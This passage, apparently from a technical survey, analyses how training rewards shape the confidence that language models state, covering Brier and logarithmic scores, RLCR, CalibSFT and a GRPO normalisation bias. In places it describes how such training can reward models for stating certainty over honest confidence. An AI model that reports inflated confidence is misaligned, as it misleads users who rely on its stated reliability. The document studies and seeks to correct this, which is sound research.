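| 0.999 | −0.80 | −0.0008 | −399 | −0.40 |

The slope of the Brier score with respect to the logit can be steeper for a small error than for a large one. At c = 0.7 the slope is −0.042, more than five times the slope at 0.99. It is steepest at about c = 0.82 and flattens as c rises further. Even for an answer that is certain to be wrong, the slope is steepest at c = 2/3.

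A high loss therefore does not guarantee a strong correction. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but the score's slope with respect to the logit is only 0.02. At 0.9 confidence, the same answer has a lower score, 0.81, but a steeper slope, 0.16.

Gradient ascent on this one logit, in very small steps, takes about 150 units of time to lower c from 0.99 to 0.7 under the Brier reward and 14 under the logarithmic reward, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Starting from 0.9, the figures are 23 and 7. Part of the difference is due to scale, since doubling the Brier reward would halve its times, but no fixed multiplier removes the dependence on the starting point. In a real network, many answers share the same weights, so a correction to answers at 0.8 may also lower those at 0.99.

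This is an old problem in neural networks. Lecture notes from FAU call it the "learning slowdown" and trace it to the flat end of the sigmoid. Chiasson, in slides based on a textbook by Michael Nielsen, gives the example of a network with one input and one output. The output starts at 0.982 when it should be 0, and the sigmoid's slope there is 0.0177. With a step size of 0.15, the first update reduces the weight from 2 to about 1.997. Under the logarithmic loss, it would fall to about 1.85.

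*Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) derives a remedy, the logarithmic loss (usually called cross-entropy), by requiring that the slope for a sigmoid output be proportional to the error. *Be Careful What You Backpropagate* (2017) instead proposes removing the sigmoid, because its flat regions slow learning and can trap the optimiser. The network then outputs c itself, and the slope with respect to that output is −2(c − p).

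The same thing happens with more than two options, where a softmax function turns several logits into probabilities that sum to 1. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds that the gradient of squared loss on softmax outputs has an extra factor proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the correct class. It proves that, because of this factor, a class takes substantially longer to reach a given probability than under cross-entropy. The factor is small when q is near 0 or 1, so a network that gives the correct class almost no probability is also slow to recover.

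### Whether the damping helps calibration

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that return decisions without generating text, treats the same factor as an advantage. According to the survey, smaller updates for confident predictions produce "an implicit regularization toward calibrated mid-range probabilities", while cross-entropy can encourage overconfidence by pushing logits to extreme values.

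The factor c(1 − c) is never negative, so it changes the speed of learning but not its direction, which depends only on whether the stated confidence c is above or below the probability p of being correct. Near certainty, the factor slows movement toward 0.99 and away from it equally. A model that starts in the middle of the range and trains briefly may well stay there, but an overconfident model that starts at 0.99 also stays roughly where it is, when calibration requires its confidence to fall.

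The second part is true in a narrower sense. The expected logarithmic slope, p − c, is also zero at the true probability, so cross-entropy does not in itself favour extreme values. Extreme values become optimal when a network can memorise its training answers, because the correctness of each answer is then certain and p is effectively 1 or 0. The Brier score has the same optimum in that case, but training approaches it more slowly.

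One clear benefit of the bounded slope is that it limits the effect of wrong labels. If a checker wrongly marks a right answer at 0.99 as wrong, the logarithmic slope in the logit is −0.99 and the Brier slope is −0.02. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) adds the two losses so that the logarithmic loss corrects confident mistakes strongly while the Brier loss keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) also trains on the sum, and *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) uses a weighted average. The slope of the plain sum in the logit is (p − c)(1 + 2c(1 − c)), which is always between 1 and 1.5 times the logarithmic slope. This removes the saturation, but near certainty nearly all of the slope comes from the logarithmic loss, so the sum is also sensitive to wrong labels there.

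*Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) describes earlier work that began training with cross-entropy, whose gradients are stronger, and then switched to squared error to refine the solution.

### Models whose confidence is an option probability

The logit analysis applies directly to typed decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. The probability that such a model assigns to its chosen option is also its confidence in that option. The best-known example is Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. The company has not published its training method, which it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but several groups have built their own versions.

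Reinforcement learning can train these probabilities on the Brier score without calculating the score's gradient directly. Let qₐ be the probability of option a, and let zₐ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model samples an option and receives the reward zₐ − qₐ. The policy gradient multiplies this reward by the gradient of ln qₐ, and Antunes and colleagues show what the result is on average:

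1. The expected update is Σ qₐ(zₐ − qₐ)∇ln qₐ, because the model samples option a with probability qₐ.
2. This equals Σ (zₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ, because qₐ∇ln qₐ = ∇qₐ.
3. This equals −½∇Σ (qₐ − zₐ)², which is half the negative gradient of the Brier score summed over all options.

With two options, the sum counts the same squared error twice, so the expected update is exactly 2(p − c)c(1 − c), as in the table. Suppose the model gives 0.99 to the wrong option. In 99% of samples it picks that option and receives −0.99, but the gradient of ln 0.99 with respect to the logit is only 0.01, so the update is small. In the other 1% it picks the right option, and the update is 99 times as large. Each case contributes −0.0098 to the expected update, for a total of −0.0196. Sampling therefore reproduces the saturation and adds noise. Antunes and colleagues sample only when the system observes just the outcome of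 the option it chose. If the right option is known, they minimise the loss directly.

*Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), which makes decisions about audio, samples options and builds a group reward whose expected value is the negative of a Brier-type loss. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, shows that subtracting the mean reward of a group of G samples only scales the expected update by 1 − 1/G.

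Yuan considers a similar-looking reward that fails. It gives the sampled option 1 − (zₐ − qₐ)², the Brier reward of its own probability, and treats that reward as a fixed number. Suppose the right option has probability 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.2. The rewards are 0.75, 0.91 and 0.96, so the right option gets the lowest reward and the least likely wrong option the highest. A low probability is a good forecast for a wrong option, but the update responds to the resulting high reward by making that option more likely. With two options, the rewards are always equal and the model learns nothing. In one run, this reward cut accuracy on sentiment-rating questions from 63.6% to 11.1%. Yuan notes that the problem doesn't arise when a model writes its confidence separately, because the model then earns the Brier reward for stating a number rather than for choosing an answer.

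Yuan's other experiments suggest that saturation is not always a serious obstacle in practice. Yuan trains a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, on 5,000 logged decisions that record only whether the chosen option was right, using squared error on that option's probability. On a task of labelling emotions in text, ECE fell from 0.251 to 0.046 while accuracy rose from 54.0% to 82.7%. On customer messages to a bank, replacing squared error with logarithmic loss changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the ranges over three training runs overlapped. However, neither task is a hard test of saturation. If the model was initially overconfident at every confidence level on the emotion task, its mean confidence started at about 0.79, where c(1 − c) is still two thirds of its maximum.

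*StartLux-Decision* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the sampled version. In a 4-billion-parameter model, calibration error was 5.1 points with ordinary cross-entropy training and 3.9 with exact gradients of an objective based on the logarithmic score. Policy gradients from sampled answers reached a similar decision score but did not improve calibration. The objective also included terms for the usefulness of the decision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either sampling or saturation.

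### Models that write their confidence in digits

A model trained with RLCR has no single logit that sets c, and its training update uses neither the slope of the reward in c, −2(c − p), nor the damped version of that slope.

What the update does contain is the difference in reward between the numbers the model could have written. Wang and colleagues treat stated confidence as a choice from a finite list of values, each with its own logit. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes the value cᵢ, uᵢ the expected Brier reward for writing it, and J the average reward over all the values. The slope of the expected reward in the logit of value i is

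πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

The factor πᵢ depends on how often the model writes a value, so it matters a great deal when the model almost never writes that value. It differs from the saturation factor c(1 − c) because it does not depend on how close the value is to 1.

Suppose p = 0.6 and the model writes 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 equally often. The expected rewards are −0.24, −0.33 and −0.392, with an average of −0.321. The slopes of the average reward with respect to the three logits are +0.027, −0.003 and −0.024, so 0.99 loses probability faster than 0.9. With a sigmoid output, the gradient would be weaker at 0.99 than at 0.9.

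For any two confidence values a and b, with b the higher, the expected reward for stating a minus that for stating b is (b − a)(a + b − 2p). The two break even when p is midway between a and b, while a lower p favors a and a higher p favors b. RLCR's correctness term doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same whichever value follows a given answer.

| Choice | Gain from the higher number if right | Loss from the higher number if wrong | Break-even p | Expected advantage of the lower number at p = 0.6 |
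|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or 0.69 | 0.0639 | 0.1161 | 0.645 | 0.0081 |
| 0.80 or 0.89 | 0.0279 | 0.1521 | 0.845 | 0.0441 |
| 0.90 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.1701 | 0.945 | 0.0621 |
| 0.60 or 0.99 | 0.1599 | 0.6201 | 0.795 | 0.1521 |

The incentive to lower the stated confidence by 0.09 is nearly eight times as large at the top of the scale as it is next to the true probability. The incentive therefore does not vanish near certainty for a model that writes its confidence in digits.

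Stating 0.99 instead of 0.90 adds 0.0099 to the reward when the answer is right and subtracts 0.1701, about 17 times as much, when it is wrong. If the probability of being right is p = 0.9, a model that states 0.99 earns more on nine answers out of ten on average, but its expected reward is 0.0081 lower per answer. The correction therefore comes from rare, large losses. A model that has seen only a few answers, all of them right, has so far earned more reward by stating 0.99 than it would have by stating 0.90.

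### Flatness near the true probability

The expected Brier reward is nearly flat only around c = p, where the stated confidence matches the probability of being correct. A confidence that is off by 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.01, and one that is off by 0.05 lowers it by only 0.0025.

Such a small difference is hard to detect, because the outcome of each answer adds far more noise. When p = 0.6, stating 0.65 instead of 0.60 raises the reward by 0.0375 if the answer is right and lowers it by 0.0625 if it is wrong. The average loss is 0.0025, with a standard deviation of about 0.049, so it takes roughly 1,500 answers for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. Stating 0.95 instead of 0.60 produces a loss that reaches this threshold in only about 30 answers.

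Changing to the logarithmic score barely helps. The same error of 0.05 lowers the expected reward by 0.0054 instead of 0.0025, but the noise also more than doubles, so the number of answers needed is still about 1,500. The expected reward under any smooth strictly proper rule is flat at its optimum, because its slope, w(c)(p − c), is zero at c = p.

The two rules differ more when stated confidence is close to 1. Stating 0.99 for answers that are right 95% of the time implies an error rate of 1% when the real one is 5%, which is a large mistake for a user who relies on those answers. Compared with stating 0.95, it lowers the expected reward by 0.0016 under the Brier score and by 0.041 under the logarithmic score.

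When a model writes its confidence to two decimal places, most of the incentive comes from the first decimal digit. At p = 0.6, writing 0.90 instead of 0.60 lowers the expected reward by 0.09, whereas writing 0.69, the worst choice of second digit, lowers it by 0.0081. A model that writes only multiples of 0.1 loses at most 0.0025 in expected reward per answer through rounding, so it has little incentive to use finer values.

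Flatness can therefore explain why a trained model remains a few points too confident, but not why a model still writes 0.95 for answers that are right 60% of the time. Correcting that error would raise the reward by a large amount, and a few dozen answers are enough to detect the gain if the model sometimes writes a lower number.

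## Confidence values the model almost never states

Policy-gradient training uses only the responses the model writes. If a model writes 0.95 in every attempt at a question with p = 0.6, the training data contain no evidence that 0.6 would earn a higher average reward. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why reinforcement learning struggles to correct overconfidence. They call the distribution of stated confidence before reinforcement learning the confidence prior, and find that it is concentrated almost entirely on a few high values.

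### How narrow the starting distribution is

Wang and colleagues gave about 37,000 mathematics questions to three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) and sampled ten responses to each question. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and even the wrong answers clustered at high confidence values. Qwen3-8B gets about 39% of such questions wrong, so if it recognised all its errors, it would state a confidence below 0.5 roughly eight times as often.

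The same pattern appears on factual questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven models 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models stated 95 or more in 91.7% of usable responses, although their accuracy ranged from only 59% to 76%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and Cacioli attributes whatever ability the stated confidence had to separate right from wrong answers to the few responses below the ceiling.

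These models always wrote their most likely token, which makes the result harder to apply to training. A model that puts 70% of its probability on 95 and 30% on 60 would write 95 every time here, but would often write 60 during reinforcement learning. Cacioli therefore shows that the most likely number rarely changes between questions. Wang and colleagues sampled responses, so their results are better evidence about exploration. Cacioli also tested only one numeric prompt, and cites other work that found more graded confidence in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B.

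The models may still have information about their errors despite the narrow range. When Cacioli averaged the seven models' stated confidence on each question, the average tracked the question's difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50.

### Why a rare value gains probability slowly

For a given answer, the slope of the expected reward in the logit of a confidence value is πᵢ(uᵢ − J), which is the first proposition of Wang and colleagues. As before, πᵢ is the probability of writing the value cᵢ, uᵢ is its expected Brier reward, and J = Σ πⱼuⱼ is the average reward. With ηᵢ for the logit, the slope follows in four steps:

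1. The softmax is πⱼ = exp(ηⱼ) / Σ exp(ηₖ).
2. If ηᵢ rises slightly, πᵢ changes at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and every other πⱼ changes at the rate −πᵢπⱼ.
3. The average reward therefore changes at the rate πᵢuᵢ − πᵢ Σ πⱼuⱼ.
4. The sum in step 3 is J, so the slope is πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

A value with a large advantage over the average therefore still has a small slope if the model hardly ever writes it.

Suppose an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being correct, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.6 in the other 2%. The expected reward is −0.3625 for stating 0.95 and −0.24 for stating 0.6, and the average is −0.3601. Stating 0.6 therefore earns 0.1201 more than average, and the slope of the average reward with respect to the logit of 0.6 is 0.02 × 0.1201 = 0.0024. If the model stated the two values equally often, the slope would be 0.5 × 0.0613 = 0.031, about 13 times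 as large, although the expected reward for each value would be the same.

The table extends the example to other starting points. The last column shows how long gradient ascent on these two logits takes to make the model state 0.6 in half of all attempts. Time is again the number of small steps multiplied by the step size.

| Share of attempts that state 0.6 | Slope for its logit | Groups of eight with no 0.6 | Time to reach 50% |
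|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 43% | 54 |
| 2% | 0.0024 | 85% | 232 |
| 0.1% | 0.00012 | 99% | 4,134 |

When a model very rarely states a confidence value such as 0.6, the training time it needs to learn to state that value is roughly inversely proportional to the value's starting probability, so most of that time passes before the model writes 0.6 regularly.

The third column shows how sampling contributes to the problem. When the model states 0.6 in 2% of responses, 85% of groups of eight responses contain no 0.6 (0.98⁸ = 0.85). In those groups, every right answer receives 0.9975 under RLCR and every wrong one −0.9025, so the rewards differ only by correctness, as they do under RLVR. About 98% of the expected push towards 0.6 comes from the 2% of responses that state it.

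If the answers in a group are also all right or all wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the group. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this happened in 28–45% of training batches when they trained models on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. The Brier term can make the rewards differ within an all-right or all-wrong group, but only if the model varies its confidence. For example, if the model gives eight wrong answers with eight different confidences, the answer with the lowest confidence gets the highest reward.

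Wang and colleagues also derive two bounds from the slope. Both use Δ, the difference in expected reward between the best and worst values on the list. The slope for value i is at most πᵢΔ. If one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute values of all the slopes add up to at most 2εΔ. In the example, Δ is 0.1225, so the second bound is 0.0049, and the actual total is 0.0048.

### Training drifts to the nearest common value

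Real models usually state several confidence values often. Suppose the model writes 0.95 in 60% of attempts, 0.85 in 38% and 0.6 in 2%, again with p = 0.6. The slopes for the three logits are −0.0152, +0.0132 and +0.0019. The best value is 0.6, but the logit of 0.85 rises almost seven times as fast because the model already writes 0.85 much more often.

Training therefore first replaces 0.95 with 0.85, which is still far too high. Once the model almost always writes 0.85, the advantage of 0.6 over the average has also shrunk to 0.0625, compared with 0.1225 for a model that almost always writes 0.95. If the same shift happens on every question, ECE falls but AUROC does not change. Wang and colleagues describe their training runs similarly, as probability moving among a few dominant values.

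Changing the scoring rule changes the rewards uᵢ but leaves the factor πᵢ in the gradient. The factor also remains when training does not sample the confidence. Li and colleagues minimise the exact expected score, which has no sampling noise, but its slope with respect to each logit is still πᵢ(uᵢ − J) with the sign reversed. Their good result on Llama 3.1 8B is evidence that the factor does not always prevent calibration.

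When the target in ordinary supervised training is 0.6, the slope for that value's logit is 1 − πᵢ, which grows as the value becomes rarer. In the first example, the slope is 0.98, about 400 times the slope from the Brier reward.

### An earlier result about whole responses

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had proved a more general version of the problem. For any prompt, they bound the size of the expected gradient by

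6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response and γ measures how sensitive the network's logits are to its weights. If all the responses that the model is likely to write earn about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when a much better response exists. They expect this to happen when training tries to reverse an existing behaviour, which is what correcting overconfidence requires.

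They tested the idea with two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of these, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved the model on those prompts. A higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output were not enough to fix this. A short supervised phase worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

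The theorem doesn't transfer directly to RLCR, because the reward also depends on correctness. If a model always states 0.95 at p = 0.6, its reward has a standard deviation of 0.93, nearly the maximum, so the bound allows a large gradient. That gradient affects whether the answer is right, but it doesn't push the model from stating 0.95 towards stating 0.6. The problem appears only once the answer is written and the model has only the confidence value left to choose, which is the case Wang and colleagues analyse.

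Razin and colleagues mention nearly deterministic outputs as a special case of their theorem, but consider them unlikely in language models except in extreme cases. That is reasonable for a whole response, which can vary in many ways. But a two-digit confidence has far fewer possible values, and a model can give the same one almost every time.

### What the missing values cost

The second proposition of Wang and colleagues puts a price on concentration. Let m be the probability that the stated confidence falls within a distance δ of p. Then

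E[(c − z)²] ≥ p(1 − p) + δ²(1 − m)

The expected Brier score is at least the unavoidable part, p(1 − p), plus δ² times the fraction of attempts whose stated confidence c is at least δ away from the true probability p. This follows from the identity in the proof for the Brier score, where the avoidable part is the average of (c − p)². That squared difference is at least δ² for each of these attempts and at least zero for the rest.

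In the running example, with δ = 0.35, only the 2% of attempts that state 0.6 fall within the band. The bound is 0.24 + 0.1225 × 0.98 = 0.3601. This equals the expected score because every other attempt misses by exactly 0.35. If a model never states anything below 0.8, its avoidable loss on an answer with p = 0.3 is at least (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25.

The inequality holds for any distribution of stated confidence, however it arose. It therefore shows that a model is penalized for concentrated confidence statements, but not that training will leave them concentrated. The explanation for persistent overconfidence depends on the first proposition and on results from actual training runs.

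### What happened when Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and, in separate runs, with two other methods, CoCA and DCPO. Each run lasted 160 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight responses per question. During training, ECE fell from 23.8–25.8% to 7.8–14.2% across the three runs. The entropy of the confidence tokens, a measure of how varied they are, stayed low throughout.

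After training, the RLCR model's stated confidence still varied too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, and 51.8% on MinervaMath, a harder set, a difference of 39.1 points. Its mean stated confidence was about 84% on MATH-500 and 75% on MinervaMath, a difference of only 9.7 points. The model was overconfident by 23 points on the harder set and somewhat underconfident on the easier one, as one would expect if training had mostly shifted a narrow range of confidence values downwards.

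The runs were less concentrated than the two-value example. Wang and colleagues report fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values per group of eight, which they consider low, but the example would average only 1.15. On the mathematics benchmarks, the trained RLCR model's most common value accounted for 33% of responses and its three most common for 68%. Because no value accounted for close to 98% of responses, the bound on the total gradient (2εΔ) barely constrains it. The bound on each rare value (πᵢΔ) still applies, and it matters most for low values, since those below 0.5 initially made up less than 5% of responses in total. Even if those responses were spread evenly across questions, about two thirds of groups of eight would contain none of them.

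Two features of real training weaken the argument further. The proposition treats the logits after each answer as separate, but in a network the same weights produce them all. A batch of 512 responses would contain about ten instances of a value that the model states 2% of the time, and if most of them earn unusually high rewards, they can make that value more likely on many questions at once. Training also usually uses an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Razin and colleagues point out that this doesn't help individual prompts with weak gradients, because other prompts in the batch still dominate. But if the push towards lower numbers is weak on nearly every question and always in the same direction, Adam may amplify it. A small gradient for a logit therefore doesn't determine how many training steps a change will take.

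The runs also used dynamic sampling, which discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Such groups provide no training signal under RLVR, but they can under RLCR, because their rewards differ with stated confidence. For example, if a group has eight wrong answers, seven with a stated confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.5, the last has an advantage of +0.57 before any rescaling. Discarding these groups removes the clearest training signal about confidence on hard questions, so part of the remaining overconfidence could come from the filter.

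### Did discrimination improve?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their training curves that the model did not learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell from 70.8–73.5% to 64.1–68.0% over the three runs. Yet in their benchmarks, RLCR averaged an AUROC of 82.36% on eight mathematics datasets, compared with 71.90% for the base model. Three repeated RLCR runs averaged 82.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the improvement was repeatable.

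The two measurements probably involve different comparisons. AUROC compares right and wrong answers across the whole dataset, so a model can score well by stating lower confidence on hard questions, even if its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Suppose a model gets 90% of attempts right on one question and 10% on another, and always states 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. Its AUROC is 0.90 over both questions and 0.50 on each one separately. Dynamic sampling removes the questions on which every attempt has the same result, and these give the easiest comparisons. If Wang and colleagues computed the curves on the filtered groups, which they do not specify, AUROC could be low there and high on the benchmarks.

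The results on individual benchmarks fit this explanation. AUROC rose from 76.1% to 94.1% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with a wide spread of difficulty, but only from 60.8% to 61.6% on MinervaMath. On eight datasets outside mathematics, average AUROC rose from 65.7% to 69.4%.

RLCR therefore does more than shift the model's average confidence. On mathematics, the model learned a good deal about which of its answers were likely to be correct, apparently mostly by recognising difficult questions. It learned much less on some other datasets, and on MinervaMath it remained overconfident and poor at identifying its errors.

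### Changing the start and keeping the reward

If the starting distribution is the obstacle, widening it should improve the result without any change to the reward. Wang and colleagues test this with CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning.

1. The base model writes 50 responses to each training question. Let q be the fraction that are right.
2. Each response gets a target confidence of 0.5q + 0.5z. If 20 of the 50 are right, q is 0.4, and the right answers get 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2.
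3. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the method draws the same number of responses for each target value, 349 for each of 100 values.
4. The model trains to write the target after every response. It trains on the reasoning and the answer only where the answer is right, so that it does not imitate its own mistakes.

The targets average q over the attempts at a question (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4). Wang and colleagues prove that this keeps the question's success probability the best single forecast under any strictly proper rule. To get the model to write the whole range of numbers, step 3 makes unusual targets as common as usual ones, which breaks the conditions of the proof.

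They then trained from both starting points with RLCR and four other methods. ReDoubt is their version of the logarithmic reward of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, applied after ordinary training for correctness. CoCA has the model state its confidence before its answer. DCPO trains confidence separately from reasoning. C3RL adds a reward based on reference accuracies and uses whole numbers from 0 to 9 for confidence. Each cell below gives the percentage from the base model and then from CalibSFT, averaged over eight mathematics datasets or eight others.

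| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.46 → 8.59 | 31.17 → 18.20 | 82.36 → 86.32 | 69.38 → 71.31 |
| ReDoubt | 16.94 → 14.28 | 23.98 → 18.89 | 81.05 → 86.99 | 69.88 → 73.93 |
| CoCA | 19.95 → 18.51 | 24.12 → 18.89 | 80.66 → 85.63 | 66.79 → 71.22 |
| DCPO | 12.16 → 10.39 | 32.41 → 17.31 | 78.21 → 85.08 | 68.13 → 72.75 |
| C3RL | 28.06 → 14.35 | 48.00 → 17.38 | 68.36 → 79.70 | 62.19 → 63.03 |

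On average, both measures improved for all five methods, and accuracy rose slightly. But ECE fell in only 61 of the 80 combinations of method and dataset. For DCPO on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, it rose from 2.3% to 13.6%. The original DCPO model had a low ECE there because its confidences clustered around its overall accuracy of 83%. Its AUROC was only 59.3%, and starting from CalibSFT raised that to 75.9%.

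The trained models also used far more distinct confidence values. Wang and colleagues measure this with the effective number of values, which gives little weight to values that appear only once or twice. For RLCR on mathematics, it rose from 6.9 to 49.4. ReDoubt, despite its logarithmic reward, had an effective number of only 3.5 when trained from the base model.

RLCR used the same reward and algorithm in both runs, so the 14.46% ECE it reached from the base model cannot be the best that the reward allows for this network. This is direct evidence that training can fail to produce honesty even when honesty is optimal under the reward.

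### Is it the breadth or the head start?

CalibSFT widens the range of confidence values the model states, but it also teaches the model roughly how confident to be in each answer. Without any reinforcement learning, it lowers ECE from 34.4% to 14.2% on mathematics and from 46.9% to 25.5% elsewhere. The later runs may therefore do better simply because they start out better calibrated, rather than because they start with a wider range of values. Results on individual benchmarks, given as ECE in per cent, help to separate these two explanations.

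| Benchmark | Base model | CalibSFT alone | RLCR from base | RLCR from CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 3.35 | 30.61 | 5.64 | 2.81 |
| MATH-500 | 13.27 | 14.06 | 7.53 | 3.89 |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 40.59 | 35.20 | 29.09 | 7.75 |
| AIME 2025 | 52.81 | 6.59 | 23.06 | 14.28 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 64.10 | 25.70 | 47.90 | 32.22 |

On GSM8K, CalibSFT made calibration much worse. The model answers about 95% of these questions correctly, but the balanced training examples had taught it to state low confidence far too often. Its AUROC was also slightly lower than the base model's. Even so, RLCR reached a lower ECE starting from the CalibSFT model than from the base model. Better initial calibration can't explain this result, but it can be explained by the wider range of confidence values the model stated after CalibSFT. The final difference is small, though,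 and the base model was already well calibrated on this benchmark.

The MATH-500 result is less clear. CalibSFT left ECE about the same but raised AUROC from 65.2% to 81.5%, so reinforcement learning began with a model that already stated lower confidence for many of its wrong answers, and it mainly had to adjust the scale of those confidence values.

Results on AIME 2025 and PopQA support the other explanation. On both benchmarks, CalibSFT alone had a lower ECE than CalibSFT followed by RLCR. The combined method beat ordinary RLCR there because of the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning undid part of what that stage had taught.

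Wang and colleagues also ran the supervised stage without balancing the targets. The resulting model had similar calibration on held-out questions (an ECE of 16.4%, compared with 14.2% with balancing) and a slightly higher AUROC, but its effective number of values was 3.3 instead of 29.9, and most of the values it stated were near 0 and 1. They did not report running RLCR from this model, which would have been a more decisive test of whether breadth or calibrated supervision mattered. Breadth would be the likely cause if RLCR did as badly from this model as from the base model, and calibrated supervision would be if it did as well as from the balanced one.

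The comparison also gives CalibSFT more computation. Generating the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours and the supervised training about 9, while a 200-step RLCR run took 127. An RLCR run from the base model with the same total budget might have narrowed the gap. The low entropy throughout the original run suggests it would not have narrowed it much, but this is a guess, since nobody tried the longer run.

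The experiment shows that the starting model matters a great deal, and the GSM8K result makes it plausible that the range of confidence values is part of the reason. We don't know how much of the improvement comes from that range and how much comes from better information about errors.

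## How group-based training distorts the confidence signal

A model that writes a wide range of confidence values can still learn the wrong ones, because GRPO trains on each response's advantage within its group rather than on the reward itself. It computes this advantage by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can reverse the direction of the update so that it favors stating certainty over stating honest confidence. GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token of the response, which keeps the direction right on average but adds a lot of noise.

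### Forecasting one shared event

The division does the most damage when all the responses in a group forecast the same event, such as whether a candidate will win an election. The outcome z is then the same for every response, and only the stated probability c differs. Suppose the event has probability p = 0.7 and the group's two responses state 0.9 and 1.0.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Expected value |
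|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Brier reward for 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |
| Advantage of 1.0, mean subtracted | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.025 |
| Advantage of 1.0, after division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Both forecasts are too high, and 1.0 is worse. Subtracting the mean correctly gives 1.0 a negative expected advantage. The division then changes that advantage to +0.4, so training makes a forecast of 1.0 more likely.

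In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, so dividing by it turns any difference into +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points out that only the sign of the difference remains. The large loss from stating 1.0 when the event doesn't happen therefore counts no more than the tiny gain when it does.

The higher forecast therefore has an expected advantage of 2p − 1, whatever the two values in the group are. With p = 0.7, training would favor a forecast of 0.9 even over the honest forecast of 0.7. Switching to another common proper scoring rule wouldn't help, because the higher forecast would still score better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't.

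### Larger groups

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximation for larger groups. Let S(c, 1) and S(c, 0) be the rewards for stating c when the event does and doesn't happen, μ₁ and μ₀ their averages over the model's forecasts, and σ₁ and σ₀ their typical standard deviations within a group. The expected advantage of stating c is then roughly

p · (S(c, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (S(c, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

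Without the divisors σ₁ and σ₀, this expression would be the true advantage. If they are equal, dividing by them only rescales the update. If σ₀ is larger, the division shrinks the penalty for confidently forecasting an event that doesn't happen.

Suppose the forecasts lie close together, with mean m and standard deviation s, and one of them is d above the mean.

1. Under the Brier reward, it earns about 2(1 − m)d more than the average forecast if the event happens, and about 2md less if it doesn't.
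2. The standard deviations of the rewards in these two cases are about 2(1 − m)s and 2ms.
3. Dividing gives an advantage of +d/s if the event happens and −d/s if it doesn't.
4. The expected advantage is therefore (2p − 1)d/s.

Without the division, it would be 2(p − m)d, which changes sign when the mean forecast m passes the true probability p. Training settles at the honest forecast because of that change of sign, which depends on the factors 1 − m and m. The division cancels those factors, so training pushes the forecasts up whenever p is above 0.5 and down whenever it is below. Other smooth proper rules have the same problem, because they multiply both rewards' slopes by the same weight w(m), which also cancels.

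The bias depends on which confidence values the model currently states. If it states all values from 0 to 1 equally often, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal by symmetry, and training starts in the right direction. The bias appears as the forecasts become concentrated away from 0.5. Bereket and Leskovec computed the advantages for p = 0.7 in groups of 1,000 and found this pattern under both the logarithmic and the Brier reward. Even when the forecasts clustered around the true 0.7, dividing by the standard deviation overstated the advantage of higher forecasts. A model that already states mostly high values has the bias from the start. For example, if it states 0.9 and 1.0 equally often, σ₀ is 19 times σ₁.

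Subtracting the mean without dividing causes no such problem, because, as noted earlier, it only scales the expected update by 1 − 1/G.

### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested this by training with four algorithms: GRPO with the division, GRPO without it, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). RLOO's baseline is the mean reward of the other responses in the group. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and uses that prediction as its baseline.

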